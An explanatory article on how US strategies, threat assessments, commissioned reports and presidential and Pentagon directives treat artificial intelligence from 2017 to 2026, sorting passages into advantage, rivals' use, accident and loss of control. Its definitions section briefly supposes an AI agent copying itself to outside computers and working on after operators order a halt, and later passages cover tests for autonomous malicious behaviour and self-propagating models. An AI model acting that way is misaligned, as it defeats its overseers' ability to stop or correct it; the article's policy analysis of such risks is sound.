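# Artificial intelligence in national security strategies and government-commissioned threat reports

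## What these documents are and who writes them

Governments publish national security strategies, defence reviews that turn security aims into military priorities, and threat assessments by their intelligence agencies. In these they state what they want to protect, what endangers it and how they mean to respond. They also pay outside bodies to study particular dangers, and some keep a register of possible emergencies. Artificial intelligence now appears in all these kinds of document, but the descriptions of it differ widely.

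These documents include strategies issued by governments and reports written by contractors. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) lists among the country's core interests that American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", should "drive the world forward". Twenty-one months earlier, a company under contract to the State Department had warned in a report to the department that AI could, in the worst case, cause an "extinction-level threat to the human species". The phrase reached the public through TIME's article *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

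A change of president explains some of the difference between the strategy and the warning, although both are connected to the same government. Procedure explains much of the rest. The strategy went out with a letter from the president, whereas three people wrote the warning and stated on its first page that they spoke only for themselves. The table compares the five kinds of document on these points, using American practice for the first four and British practice for risk registers.

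| Document | Who orders it | Who drafts it | Who approves it | How often | What it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security strategy | Congress, by statute | National Security Council | The president | Yearly in law, much less often in practice | Later strategies, which must follow it |
| Defence review (National Defense Strategy) | Congress, by statute | The Pentagon | The defense secretary | Every four years | Military planning and budget proposals |
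| Threat assessment | Congress, by statute | National Intelligence Council, with the agencies | Director of National Intelligence | Yearly | Nothing |
| Commissioned study | A department or Congress | Outside authors | The authors | Usually once | Nothing |
| Risk register | The government | Cabinet Office and other departments | Ministers | Every one to three years | Nothing directly; planners use it |

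### The president's strategy and the Pentagon's

U.S. law requires the president to send Congress a national security strategy every year, on the same day as the budget. A new president must send an additional one within 150 days of taking office. The requirement, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, dates from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganised the Defense Department. The strategy must cover the country's vital interests and goals, the foreign policy and defence capabilities needed to deter aggression, the short- and long-term uses of national power, and whether the country's capabilities are adequate to the strategy.

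Presidents have not kept strictly to the timetable. Barack Obama issued two strategies in eight years, in 2010 and 2015. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and released his strategy on 4 December (Pompilio, 2025, *Trump Administration Releases 2025 National Security Strategy*), more than five months after the 150-day deadline. Still, every administration since Ronald Reagan's has produced one. The National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, typically compiles the text for the president's signature, according to the U.S. Army War College's *National Security Strategy (NSS)*.

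A national security strategy does not give any agency money or new legal powers. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2015 National Security Strategy* (2017) observes that presidents have tended to list broad priorities without detailing which rank highest or how to achieve each one. In December 2011, Congress gave the president 270 days to submit a plan, with a timeline, for carrying out part of the May 2010 strategy.

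The national security strategy takes effect through other documents. The National Defense Strategy must support it, and the Director of National Intelligence must make the four-yearly national intelligence strategy consistent with it. After each new national security strategy, the White House science office must also send Congress a companion paper, most recently the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). These documents also have an audience outside the government. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Strategy* describes them as a way to guide policy and resources and to convey intent at home and abroad. A statement about AI in a national security strategy therefore gives departments a general direction but seldom specific instructions.

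The defence review is more binding. Its present form comes from section 941 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2017. Under the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense* section, the secretary must issue a National Defense Strategy every four years in January, or as soon as possible after taking up the post if newly appointed following a presidential election. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior military officer, advises on it. The secretary must name the priority missions and the most critical threats, explain how the department will rank them, and list the major investments of the next five years. Each February the secretary also issues Defense Planning Guidance, which directs how every part of the department prepares its programme and budget proposals, so an AI priority in the strategy has a regular route into spending plans.

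The *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) of the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, opens with a memorandum from the secretary, dated 23 January 2026, to those who have to act on the strategy, including senior Pentagon leaders, the combatant commanders and the directors of the defence agencies. *The United States' 2026 National Defence Strategy* (Clapp and Engel, 2026) finds that the strategy continues the change of course in the 2025 security strategy, as it is meant to under the statute.

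No statute requires Britain to hold security and defence reviews. Ministers decide when to order one, set its terms of reference and choose who will write it, so the timing and form vary between reviews.

### Assessments, studies and registers

An intelligence threat assessment is a judgment of what could harm the country, not a policy for dealing with it. In the United States, section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Director of National Intelligence to send the intelligence and armed services committees of Congress a report on worldwide threats by the first Monday in February each year. The director must prepare it in coordination with the heads of the intelligence agencies and testify about it in public if the committees ask.

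The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) also missed that deadline, with an assessment that draws on information up to 14 March. Director Tulsi Gabbard presented it to the Senate and House intelligence committees on 18 and 19 March, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Congressional Testimonies 2026* (2026). The agencies describe their work as "independent, and unvarnished". But the foreword credits President Trump with sealing the Mexican border and repeats the White House strategy's account of American strengths, so the assessment separates judgment from policy less clearly than the definition does.

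A commissioned study begins with a government agency that wants a question answered. In October 2022 the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone AI, a four-person company, won the contract, worth $250,000 according to TIME, and delivered 247 pages in February 2024. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the report's executive summary, states that its contents are "the responsibility of the authors" and do not reflect the views of the State Department or the government.

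Disclaimers like this let the department pay for a report without adopting its conclusions, and let the authors make arguments that no department would endorse. Neither the disclaimer nor the payment shows whether officials agree with the report.

Congress also orders studies, often by passing a law that creates a commission. An early example is the commission on the future role of American nuclear weapons, which Congress provided for in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved. According to notes in the U.S. Code, its members were to obtain a study from the National Academy of Sciences and report by May 1993. A commission of this kind has more standing than a contractor, but its recommendations are not binding until Congress or the president acts on them.

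Officials use risk registers to compare possible emergencies, such as floods, cyberattacks and pandemics, and decide what to prepare for. They usually give each risk a score. In Britain the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, has published a National Risk Register since 2008. It is the public counterpart of a classified assessment, for which each department studies the risks in its own field. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 separately requires police forces, councils and other emergency responders to assess risks and plan for them. They draw on the national register but do not have to follow it.

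### Clearance and secrecy

Official texts normally go through clearance before they are published. The drafting office circulates the text to departments with a stake in the subject, which object or propose changes. The drafters then settle the disputes or pass them up to someone senior enough to decide. For the 2026 threat assessment, the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint judgments, worked with every part of the intelligence community and with the wider government.

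Little of this bargaining becomes public, but it leaves traces. The 2025 strategy says that such documents customarily try to cover too much, including every region and topic for fear that an omission will look like "a blind spot or a snub". It promises to avoid this, but a contributor to the LSE USAPP blog (2025), a London School of Economics site on American politics, finds it incoherent and blames bureaucratic wrangling. Clearance probably favours statements that no department has a reason to fight, such as calls for American leadership in AI, over warnings of human extinction, which imply a demand for drastic action.

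The Gladstone report draws on conversations with more than two hundred people, including American, British and Canadian officials and contacts at the leading AI companies, but none of them had to put their name to it.

Secrecy rules, which differ between documents, also affect what the public can read. The law originally required the national security strategy in both classified and unclassified form. In 2016 Congress tried to require a classified report with an optional public summary instead, but the amendment had no effect because it got one word wrong in quoting the phrase it was meant to replace. Congress corrected the error in 2019. Presidents have nonetheless continued to publish an unclassified strategy, a practice Reagan began in 1987.

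*The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that Congress first wanted the National Defense Strategy to be classified. Congress believed that public documents had failed to set out trade-offs clearly and that secrecy would encourage candour. As a result, the public texts shrank from an average of 86 pages under the older system of reviews to 18. Since December 2022, the law has required both a classified and an unclassified version, and has barred the Pentagon from offering only a summary as the unclassified one. CSIS nonetheless describes the public text as a summary, and finds it unclear whether a classified version of the 2026 strategy exists.

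The threat assessment, by contrast, must be unclassified, and the agencies may add a classified annex only to protect their sources and methods. Its public text should therefore be closer to the full version than that of the other two American documents, although the agencies offer policymakers more in a classified setting.

### Terms for AI and its dangers

Competition framing means presenting AI chiefly as something a country must lead in, with the danger being that a rival gets ahead. A clear example is the intelligence agencies' statement that China aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030.

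Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by a person or a state to cause harm, as when a criminal gang has a model write software that locks a hospital out of its records. Harris and colleagues call the gravest forms "weaponization". Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and it can happen without ill intent from anyone. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to outside computers and keep working after its operators order it to halt.

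A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on a national or global scale, whatever the cause. Harris and colleagues expressly include events that would lead to human extinction. A pandemic from an engineered virus would qualify whether terrorists designed the virus with AI's help or an AI system beyond human control caused its release. Much misuse of AI causes harm on a far smaller scale.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. RAND, an American research organisation, counts models as frontier AI if they match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development. The models the term covers therefore change over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was frontier AI when the Gladstone report came out but no longer is.

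Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most cognitive work, such as one that could stand in for a lawyer, a chemist and a military planner. Definitions vary. TIME defines it as a system that performs most tasks at or above human level. Harris and colleagues use a stricter definition, a system that can outperform humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain. Two officials could therefore agree on what a machine can do but disagree about whether it is AGI.

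### Four labels for passages on AI

A single document can frame AI in several ways, so it makes more sense to sort passages than whole texts. Four labels cover most of what governments write about AI. "Advantage" covers passages on what a country gains by leading in AI or loses by falling behind. "Rivals' use" covers what other states or hostile groups do with AI. "Accident" covers systems that fail or behave unexpectedly while people can still intervene, such as a targeting program that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. "Loss of control" has the meaning given above. Competition framing usually combines advantage and rivals' use.

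All four occur within two pages of the 2026 threat assessment. The U.S. Intelligence Community writes that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", and that China is driving the adoption of AI at scale, at home and abroad. The agencies also caution that military and intelligence applications need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment, a concern that fits best under accident. They call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". Only a generous reading would classify that sentence as loss of control, since it could equally refer to ordinary supervision of tools, and the agencies do not describe how control might fail.

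Harris and colleagues worry about systems that escape human control, but they also fear that foreign actors will steal American models and use them against the United States, and they concede that excessive regulation could harm the country's competitiveness. The White House also combines two framings in its August 2026 science strategy, writing that approaching or achieving AGI could present "fundamentally new opportunities and threats".

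## AI in US national security and defense strategies, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017, American presidents have issued three national security strategies (2017, 2022 and 2025), and the Pentagon has issued three National Defense Strategies (2018, 2022 and 2026). The White House published its science and technology strategy in August 2026. Most of the AI passages in the 2025 and 2026 documents concern advantage, in the sense of the four labels above. The closest reference to loss of control in these documents is a three-word entry in an appendix.

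### The turn to great power competition, 2017 to 2022

*Unpacking Trump's National Security Strategy* (Acton, Brechenmacher and colleagues, 2026) is a set of short comments by scholars at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, comparing the 2025 strategy with its predecessors. Frances Brown credits Trump's first strategy, in 2017, with the "seminal shift" to great power competition. Michael Nelson, a technologist, counts eighteen uses of the word "data" in the 2017 text and notes its concrete proposals for protecting and using data. The 2017 strategy also includes a warning that adversaries were targeting media, political processes, financial networks and personal data. This warning concerns rivals' use of digital information in general, not AI in particular.

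The Pentagon's 2018 strategy applied the same idea to the armed forces. According to CSIS, it declared that competition between states had replaced terrorism as the main concern of national security, and it ranked China and Russia as equal priorities. Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop (*New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’*, 2026) that the 2018 and 2022 strategies both treated emerging technologies as "the cornerstone of American military dominance". She listed AI first, followed by hypersonic weapons, quantum technology, directed energy (lasers and similar weapons) and biotechnology. On her description, both strategies treated AI as a source of advantage.

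According to Brown, Joe Biden's 2022 security strategy kept the focus on strategic competition but also pushed for cooperation on transnational problems. Brown does not place AI in either category, and it could belong in both. A Chinese lead in military AI would be a matter of rivalry, while an AI system that escaped its operators might harm Americans and Chinese alike. The Pentagon's strategy of the same year is easier to classify. According to DefenseScoop, it presented technology as an arena of great power competition in which American ingenuity would outpace Beijing.

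That defence strategy also called for the Pentagon to be a "fast follower" of commercial technology, letting companies develop new tools and then adopting them quickly. CNAS (2026) argues that GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI service, has since undermined this assumption by showing that the government can sometimes be an early adopter.

The 2022 National Defense Strategy described climate change as a "destabilizing and potentially catastrophic" challenge, a phrase that CSIS singles out as a sign of the Biden administration's wider priorities. A defense strategy can therefore cover dangers other than threats from other states. A president who regarded loss of control over AI as a comparable danger could have the Pentagon write about it in the same way.

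### AI passages in the strategies of 2025 and 2026

The table lists every AI passage in the second Trump administration's security and defence strategies. For the administration's science and technology strategy, it lists the most important passages and leaves out passing references to AI as a research tool or a skill to teach.

| Document | Where the passage sits | What it concerns | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
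| Security strategy, 2025 | p. 5, core foreign policy interests | US technology and standards leading the world | Advantage |
| Security strategy, 2025 | p. 14, energy | Energy supply that helps keep the lead in AI | Advantage |
| Security strategy, 2025 | p. 21, Asia | Research in fields that will decide military power | Advantage |
| Security strategy, 2025 | p. 23, Asia | Gulf states' support for American AI | Advantage |
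| Security strategy, 2025 | p. 28, Middle East | Investment in AI and other industries | Advantage |
| Defence strategy, 2026 | Introduction, defence industry | Adopting AI to increase arms production | Advantage |
| Science strategy, 2026 | p. 4, battlefield priorities | An edge in military AI and autonomy | Advantage |
| Science strategy, 2026 | p. 7, resilience | A centre for sharing information on AI security threats | Probably rivals' use |
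| Science strategy, 2026 | p. 8, emerging technologies | The approach or arrival of AGI | Advantage, with an unspecified threat |
| Science strategy, 2026 | p. 14, investment | Limits on American money for adversaries' AI | Rivals' use |
| Science strategy, 2026 | p. 15, data exports | Foreign actors training AI on Americans' data | Rivals' use |
| Science strategy, 2026 | p. 20, list of technologies | Research on "interpretability and control" | Accident or loss of control |

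### Five mentions in the 2025 strategy

The White House's 2025 National Security Strategy mentions AI five times in 29 pages. The most prominent mention is in the goal of having American technology and standards drive the world forward. This is the last of five listed foreign policy interests, after the Western Hemisphere, the Indo-Pacific economy, Europe and the Middle East. The strategy calls all five "core, vital national interests" that the country neglects at its peril, so AI ranks high in the document even though it takes up little space.

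The second mention is in a passage on "energy dominance", which argues that cheap and abundant oil, gas, coal and nuclear power will create jobs, cut costs, support new factories and help maintain the American advantage in technologies such as AI. AI leadership depends on energy supply because the data centres that train and run AI models use a great deal of electricity. The same paragraph rejects "Net Zero" and climate policy on the ground that they subsidise America's adversaries.

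AI appears next in the section on Asia, which is largely about China. There the White House calls for research to preserve the American lead in military and dual-use technology (which has both civilian and military applications), with emphasis on the fields where that lead is greatest. It names undersea warfare, space and nuclear weapons, then adds AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems, which it says "will decide the future of military power", and the energy these need. This is the only one of the five passages on AI that discusses its use in war.

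The other two passages are commercial, treating AI as an export and a reason for closer ties. The strategy credits President Trump with winning the Gulf states' support for "America's superior AI technology" during his visits in May 2025, and proposes enlisting European and Asian allies in a similar way. Five pages later, it lists AI with nuclear energy and defence technology among the industries that could make the Middle East a source and destination of international investment.

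All five mentions of AI therefore concern advantage. None describes how China, Russia or a terrorist group uses AI, so the strategy takes a narrower view than most discussions of AI competition. It implies a rival in the passage on Asia and criticizes "grand-scale intellectual property theft" on the same page, but it does not connect the theft to AI.

None of the strategy's references to AI concern misuse, accidents or loss of control. Its calls for infrastructure that can "prevent or mitigate any events that might harm the American people" and for a country that no "adversary or danger" can hold at risk are general enough that they could cover such events. The strategy also tells the intelligence agencies to monitor technological advances around the world for threats to American security and prosperity. An official seeking authority to study dangerous AI could cite any of these passages.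 But the order to the agencies appears in a paragraph on supply chains and critical minerals, and nothing suggests that any of the passages was meant to address loss of control over AI.

The strategy was reportedly in large part the work of one official, Michael Anton, who has since left the government. James Acton of Carnegie writes that it was not the product of the usual compromise, and his colleague Eugene Rumer sees no apparent input from the bureaucracy. The LSE blog, by contrast, blamed bureaucratic wrangling for the strategy's incoherence. If Acton and Rumer are right, objections from other departments cannot explain why the strategy omits AI's dangers.

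### Omissions and the case for a short strategy

Several of Acton's colleagues criticise the strategy for its omissions. Leonardo Martinez-Diaz thinks its time horizon extends no further than the next deal, so problems that need decades of attention, such as climate change and pandemics, "disappear from view". The same objection would apply to dangers from AI systems not yet built, which Martinez-Diaz does not mention. Nelson notes that the words "data", "information", "media" and "internet" never appear, and regrets that there is no plan for working with allies on digital policy. According to Jane Munga, the Africa section omits technology and AI altogether, a reversal from the Biden administration, which had a digital programme for the continent.

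Nelson also concedes that other initiatives, including the administration's AI Action Plan, show that some White House staff understand how much high-quality data matters to research and growth. A subject missing from the strategy can still receive attention elsewhere in the government.

The White House defends leaving things out as the remedy for the unfocused strategies of the past, writing that "to focus on everything is to focus on nothing". This argument has considerable merit, because a department given dozens of equal priorities cannot tell which to fund first. Some of the Carnegie scholars also see the benefit. Acton dislikes the strategy's vision but finds it relatively detailed and largely coherent, and Aaron David Miller contrasts the document's sharp prose with the "mile-wide, inch-deep" style of earlier strategies. Brown disagrees and finds an overall global logic hard to make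 out.

Brevity is a better reason for leaving out distant regions than for leaving out the threat AI might pose. The strategy lists AI among the country's core interests, which implies that the field matters greatly to the country, and it puts "the continued survival and safety of the United States" first among its aims. Anyone who believed that advanced AI could threaten that survival would have to treat the threat as a central concern, even in a short document. Omitting it requires a further judgment, such as that the danger is remote or that another document should cover it, and the strategy states no such judgment.

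### Counting words in the 2026 defence strategy

The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 has even less on AI. "AI appears once — for factories, not warfighting", Pettyjohn told DefenseScoop. The blog post *Fleshing Out the America First Framework as Peace Through Strength Projections* (2026) reprints the strategy's introduction, which mentions AI only under the last of four priorities, to "supercharge" the defence industry. The department means to raise production by building capacity, helping innovators, adopting new technology "like artificial intelligence (AI)" and removing regulations that stand in the way.

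The introduction also promises a wider range of contacts between the American and Chinese militaries, to support strategic stability and keep incidents from escalating. These contacts would be a natural setting for discussing accidents with military AI, but the document does not make that connection.

DefenseScoop found that the sentence on AI was also the only one in the 34-page document to contain the word "technology". It counted more than 70 references to tech in some form in the 2022 strategy and more than 20 in the 2018 strategy. According to Pettyjohn, the 2026 text does not mention hypersonics, quantum technology or directed energy.

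These figures are not quite comparable. The 2026 figure counts a single word, whereas references to tech "in some form" could include "technologies" and "technological". DefenseScoop also does not adjust for document length. But the fall from more than 70 to one is so large that it probably reflects a real drop in emphasis despite these problems.

Pettyjohn considers the drop serious because the strategy influences investment and weapons. She reads the text as a bet that the United States can outproduce China rather than outthink it. She thinks the bet will lose because China has more shipyards, more manufacturing capacity and a larger industrial workforce. She accepts the competition framing and wants the strategy to include more about winning with technology. DefenseScoop reports no complaint that the Pentagon had left out the dangers of AI itself.

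CSIS uses a different measure, the share of text that each of the last three defence strategies gives to the main issues. It finds a major shift towards homeland and hemispheric defence, while China and the Indo-Pacific still take up a significant part of the document. It also counts 47 references to President Trump. The think tank treats its text shares as a rough guide, and its comparison of words with resources shows why:

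- Climate change had a prominent place in the 2022 strategy, but the Biden administration's own count put its yearly budget requests for it at only $3 billion to $5 billion.
- Homeland security dominates the 2026 strategy, yet the troops deployed on such missions make up less than 1 percent of the total force.
- The 2026 strategy does not mention Taiwan. Classified guidance from March 2025 reportedly made stopping a Chinese seizure of the island the department's "sole pacing scenario", the case that it plans its forces around.

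Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, appears only three times in the strategy by DefenseScoop's count, although outside estimates cited by CSIS put its cost over two decades at between $252 billion and $3.6 trillion.

Word counts are decent evidence of what an administration wants to emphasise in public, but not of what it spends money on or worries about. This is especially true of the defence strategy, because KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* describes the public version as more a messaging device than a full strategy of ends, ways and means. The Pentagon also has a separate AI strategy, which establishes AI as "a central pillar of national power", according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The single mention of AI in the January 2026 defence strategy therefore cannot mean that the department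 had lost interest in it.

Counting references is also a weak way to assess how a government treats catastrophic risk, because it doesn't show what each passage is about. Seventy references to technology could all be about weapons and procurement, and one sentence about a system that ignores its operators would matter more than any of them.

### The science and technology strategy of August 2026

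The National Security Science and Technology Strategy, from the White House science office, has the longest treatment of AI. It makes AI and autonomy one of three priority areas for the battlefield, along with undersea warfare and space. It attributes the three to the 2025 strategy, but the passage in that strategy listed AI and autonomous systems separately and also named nuclear weapons and quantum computing. The new strategy places nuclear forces under defence of the homeland and moves quantum technology to a list of fields that might transform security later.

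The aims for the three areas also differ. The United States is to have "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, while the goal for AI and autonomy is "competitive advantage in the rapidly evolving area" of national security applications. The wording for AI is more modest, perhaps because the science office thinks a lead there is harder to hold.

The office writes that "significant uncertainty" remains about how some rapidly evolving technologies will affect national security, and when. It concludes that agencies should repeatedly assess emerging technologies, examining matters such as single points of failure, the use of technology in current wars and the long-term effects of scientific discovery. It also concludes that the United States should lead in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, the fields that could change most. Guarding against surprise "cannot mean halting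 technological progress", the office writes, because leadership reduces the risk that a breakthrough will catch the country unprepared.

That reasoning holds for a breakthrough in a rival's laboratory, but it is much weaker for accidents and loss of control, because the country with the most advanced systems would probably encounter their unexpected behaviour first. The office does not discuss accidents or loss of control. It mentions the threats that AGI could bring but names none, whereas under biotechnology it specifies an adversary's engineered bioweapons.

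The AI-related dangers that the strategy does describe come from abroad. Foreign actors might use Americans' personal data to train AI, and American investors might finance an adversary's military technology. The office also mentions a planned centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which operators of critical infrastructure would share information about AI security threats. The administration had already called for this centre in its AI Action Plan.

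A passage on "cooperative mutual restraint" leaves room for a different approach. The office argues that agreed limits can deny rivals an advantage and save American resources for higher priorities, and cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on weapons of mass destruction in outer space. Its future assessments are to identify where else restraint would serve American interests. AI is not among the examples, but nothing in the passage rules it out, and an official who favoured limits on some military uses of AI could cite it to argue for them on grounds of national advantage.

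The three-word entry is in the appendix, a list of fourteen critical technology areas. The office names twelve research fields under AI and autonomy, including robotics, swarms, autonomous command and control, and "interpretability and control". Interpretability is the study of how an AI model arrives at its outputs. Researchers hope it will help them detect a model whose aims differ from its operators' instructions. The office does not explain "control", which could mean keeping such a model within limits or, in the ordinary engineering sense, making a machine do its job reliably. It presents all twelve fields as areas where America should lead, so the entry supports research relevant to loss of control but contains no warning that control might fail.

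The entry may still have practical effects. Agencies are to keep a dedicated research focus on the listed areas, and the science office and the National Security Council will coordinate more detailed plans for each. A plan for AI could turn "interpretability and control" into a funded programme. The strategy also encourages technical risk-taking, calls on agencies to reverse "overly risk-averse cultures" in federally funded research, and supports wider use of waivers from testing and evaluation rules. Agencies are also to cut red tape "while protecting safety and security". How agencies balance these instructions will matter more for AI than for most technologies on the list, because testing is one of the main ways to find out how a model behaves before anyone relies on it.

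The Royal Australian Air Force reports a different objection in study material on "the new tech strategy", apparently this one. Critics say that focusing on large foundation models, the general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many tasks, could crowd out alternatives, reduce military flexibility and strengthen China's position. The strategy's text only partly supports this objection, since foundation models are one of the twelve AI fields in the appendix. Like Pettyjohn's complaint about the defence strategy, the objection is about how best to compete.

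## US presidential and Pentagon directives on AI

A directive requires named officials to take specific actions, often by a set date. National security strategies seldom do this, and the 2025 strategy's passages on AI set no deadlines. Language about risk therefore has more force in a directive than in a strategy. If a president orders an agency to test whether AI models can help someone build a biological weapon, the agency has to find staff, design the tests and report the results.

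Directives have limited force. They usually depend on money from Congress, give outsiders no right to sue over a missed task, and last only as long as a president wants them to. In June 2026 Donald Trump cancelled his predecessor's detailed orders on AI risk in a single sentence.

### Memorandum 25 and the testing of frontier models

Those orders were in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, or Memorandum 25, which Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024. Much of it concerns competition. The White House warned that a government slow to use AI "risks losing ground to strategic competitors", and told agencies to attract foreign AI experts and protect American AI secrets from spies. The White House also ordered work on dangers from the models themselves, whoever builds them.

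The main task went to the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Within 180 days the institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests had to assess whether a model could:

- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior";
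- automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities.

The Energy Department was to lead on nuclear and radiological risks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects classified networks, was to develop classified tests of how much models could help with cyberattacks.

The last two items on the list relate most closely to loss of control, because a model that could run an attack without guidance and produce more models like itself would be hard to stop. The White House treated these as capabilities to measure and did not predict that any model would escape its operators' control. Its definition of AI safety, though, covers harm from "unintended behavior" as well as from misuse.

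All the testing required the developers' consent. If the institute found that a model could seriously harm the public, it was to tell the developer and recommend remedies, but the memorandum gave it no power to block a release. The rules for the government's own use of AI were stricter. Agencies had to prohibit uses with unacceptable risks. They also had to apply minimum safeguards, including testing and monitoring, to "high-impact" uses and inventory those uses every year, although they could grant waivers.

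Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, two days before its 90-day tasks were due. The deadline for testing two models fell in April 2025, when Trump was president.

### What the AI Action Plan kept and dropped

Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had called for Memorandum 25 but left the memorandum formally in place until June 2026. The testing body also continued to operate, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026), CAISI remained the industry's main government contact for testing, and the risks it was to evaluate included cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

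The *2025 AI Action Plan*, released on 23 July 2025, continued this work. It recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models, in partnership with their developers, for risks in areas "such as" cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The list omits autonomy, which Memorandum 25 had named. The words "such as" leave CAISI free to test for it, but the plan does not require this. The plan also dropped the earlier deadlines. Most of its recommended actions name a lead agency, but none sets a date for the tests.

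The reason for testing also shifted towards competition. The U.S. government argued that risks in American models probably preview what foreign adversaries will soon possess. It told CAISI to examine adversaries' models for backdoors and asked the intelligence agencies to help collect information on foreign frontier AI projects. However, the plan was stricter than its predecessor on biological risk in one respect, because it called for enforceable rules requiring federally funded institutions to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers.

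The plan also acknowledges how little experts know about frontier models. It says technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The programme's stated purpose is to let the government use AI more fully in national security, but the same research could help people detect and correct a system that was slipping out of their control.

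### The Pentagon's memorandum on speed

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy on 9 January, two weeks before the National Defense Strategy, which contains a single reference to AI. The AI strategy is a six-page memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth, who calls military AI a race and orders the department to become an "AI-first" force. Seven "pace-setting projects" must each give users a first demonstration within six months. One is to develop AI agents that support commanders "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

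Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He does not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how well a system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. On that reading, the Pentagon accepts that it may field systems that do not entirely do what their users want. Hegseth might instead mean agreement between offices, since he uses "aligned" elsewhere for policies that match one another, but the researchers' meaning seems more likely in a strategy about AI.

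The claim is reasonable for some systems and reckless for others. An assistant that occasionally misreads a supply request does little damage, and waiting for a flawless one would mean forgoing its benefits. An agent that misreads its instructions while helping to select targets could kill the wrong people or widen a war. Hegseth does not say at what point a misaligned system would be too dangerous to use.

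Several orders put the preference for speed into practice. The Department of War wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find a new model's faults. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any non-statutory requirement, and Hegseth wants officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services were to include language permitting "any lawful use".

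### NSPM-11, clause by clause

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June to replace Memorandum 25, has four pillars. Adoption means getting the most advanced models to national security staff without delay, and adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source systems to government work. Assurance requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable for civil liberties and bars the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. The table lists the main orders that follow from these pillars.

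| Clause | Task | Responsible | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Update the directive on autonomous weapons, then review it yearly | Secretary of War | 3 September |
| 3(b) | End contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy | Secretary of War, intelligence director, other agency heads | No date |
| 3(c) | Issue rules for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, White House budget office | 3 September |
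| 3(d) | Issue a classified annex | Not named | 3 September |
| 3(f) | Rescind Memorandum 25 | The president | Immediate |
| 4(a) | Speed up buying of advanced models from several vendors | Secretary of War, intelligence agencies | 3 October |
| 4(b) | Plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range | White House science adviser, budget office | 3 September |
| 4(c) | Help willing companies protect their models | Pentagon, Energy Department, intelligence director, NSA | 3 October |
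| 4(e) | Collect intelligence on threatening foreign AI | Intelligence director | No date |
| 4(f) | Start exchanges of AI data and models between agencies | Pentagon, Energy Department, intelligence director, NSA | 3 October |
| 5(b) | Start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Federal personnel office | 3 October |
| 5(c) | Train staff to use AI and know its limits | Pentagon, intelligence director | 3 October |
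| 5(d) | Give priority to research on reliable and controllable AI | All agencies concerned | No date |
| 5(e) | Write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Pentagon, intelligence director, NSA | 3 October |
| 5(f) | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Pentagon through the NSA, intelligence director | 3 October |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the signing justifies the rescission by saying that Memorandum 25 imposed "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors. The second charge fits the memorandum poorly, since it called for simpler procurement so that the government could use a wide range of AI systems in a competitive market. Agencies may still have come to rely on one supplier, but the memorandum did not require this.

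In Memorandum 25, the president ordered tests of frontier models before release for dangerous abilities, specifically including autonomous malicious behaviour. NSPM-11, which replaced it, has no equivalent order, and its testing clauses concern systems that the government itself will use. CAISI can continue the pre-release tests under its 2025 instructions.

The clause on a joint risk-management strategy is mainly about protecting AI from attackers, although the strategy's name sounds broader. The White House gives its purpose as ensuring the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of critical AI systems, which are the standard aims of information security. Officials could interpret "risk management" more widely. The intelligence clause similarly covers foreign AI technology, applications and even regulations that threaten American security or competitiveness. A dangerous accident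 in a foreign laboratory might qualify, although the clause does not mention one.

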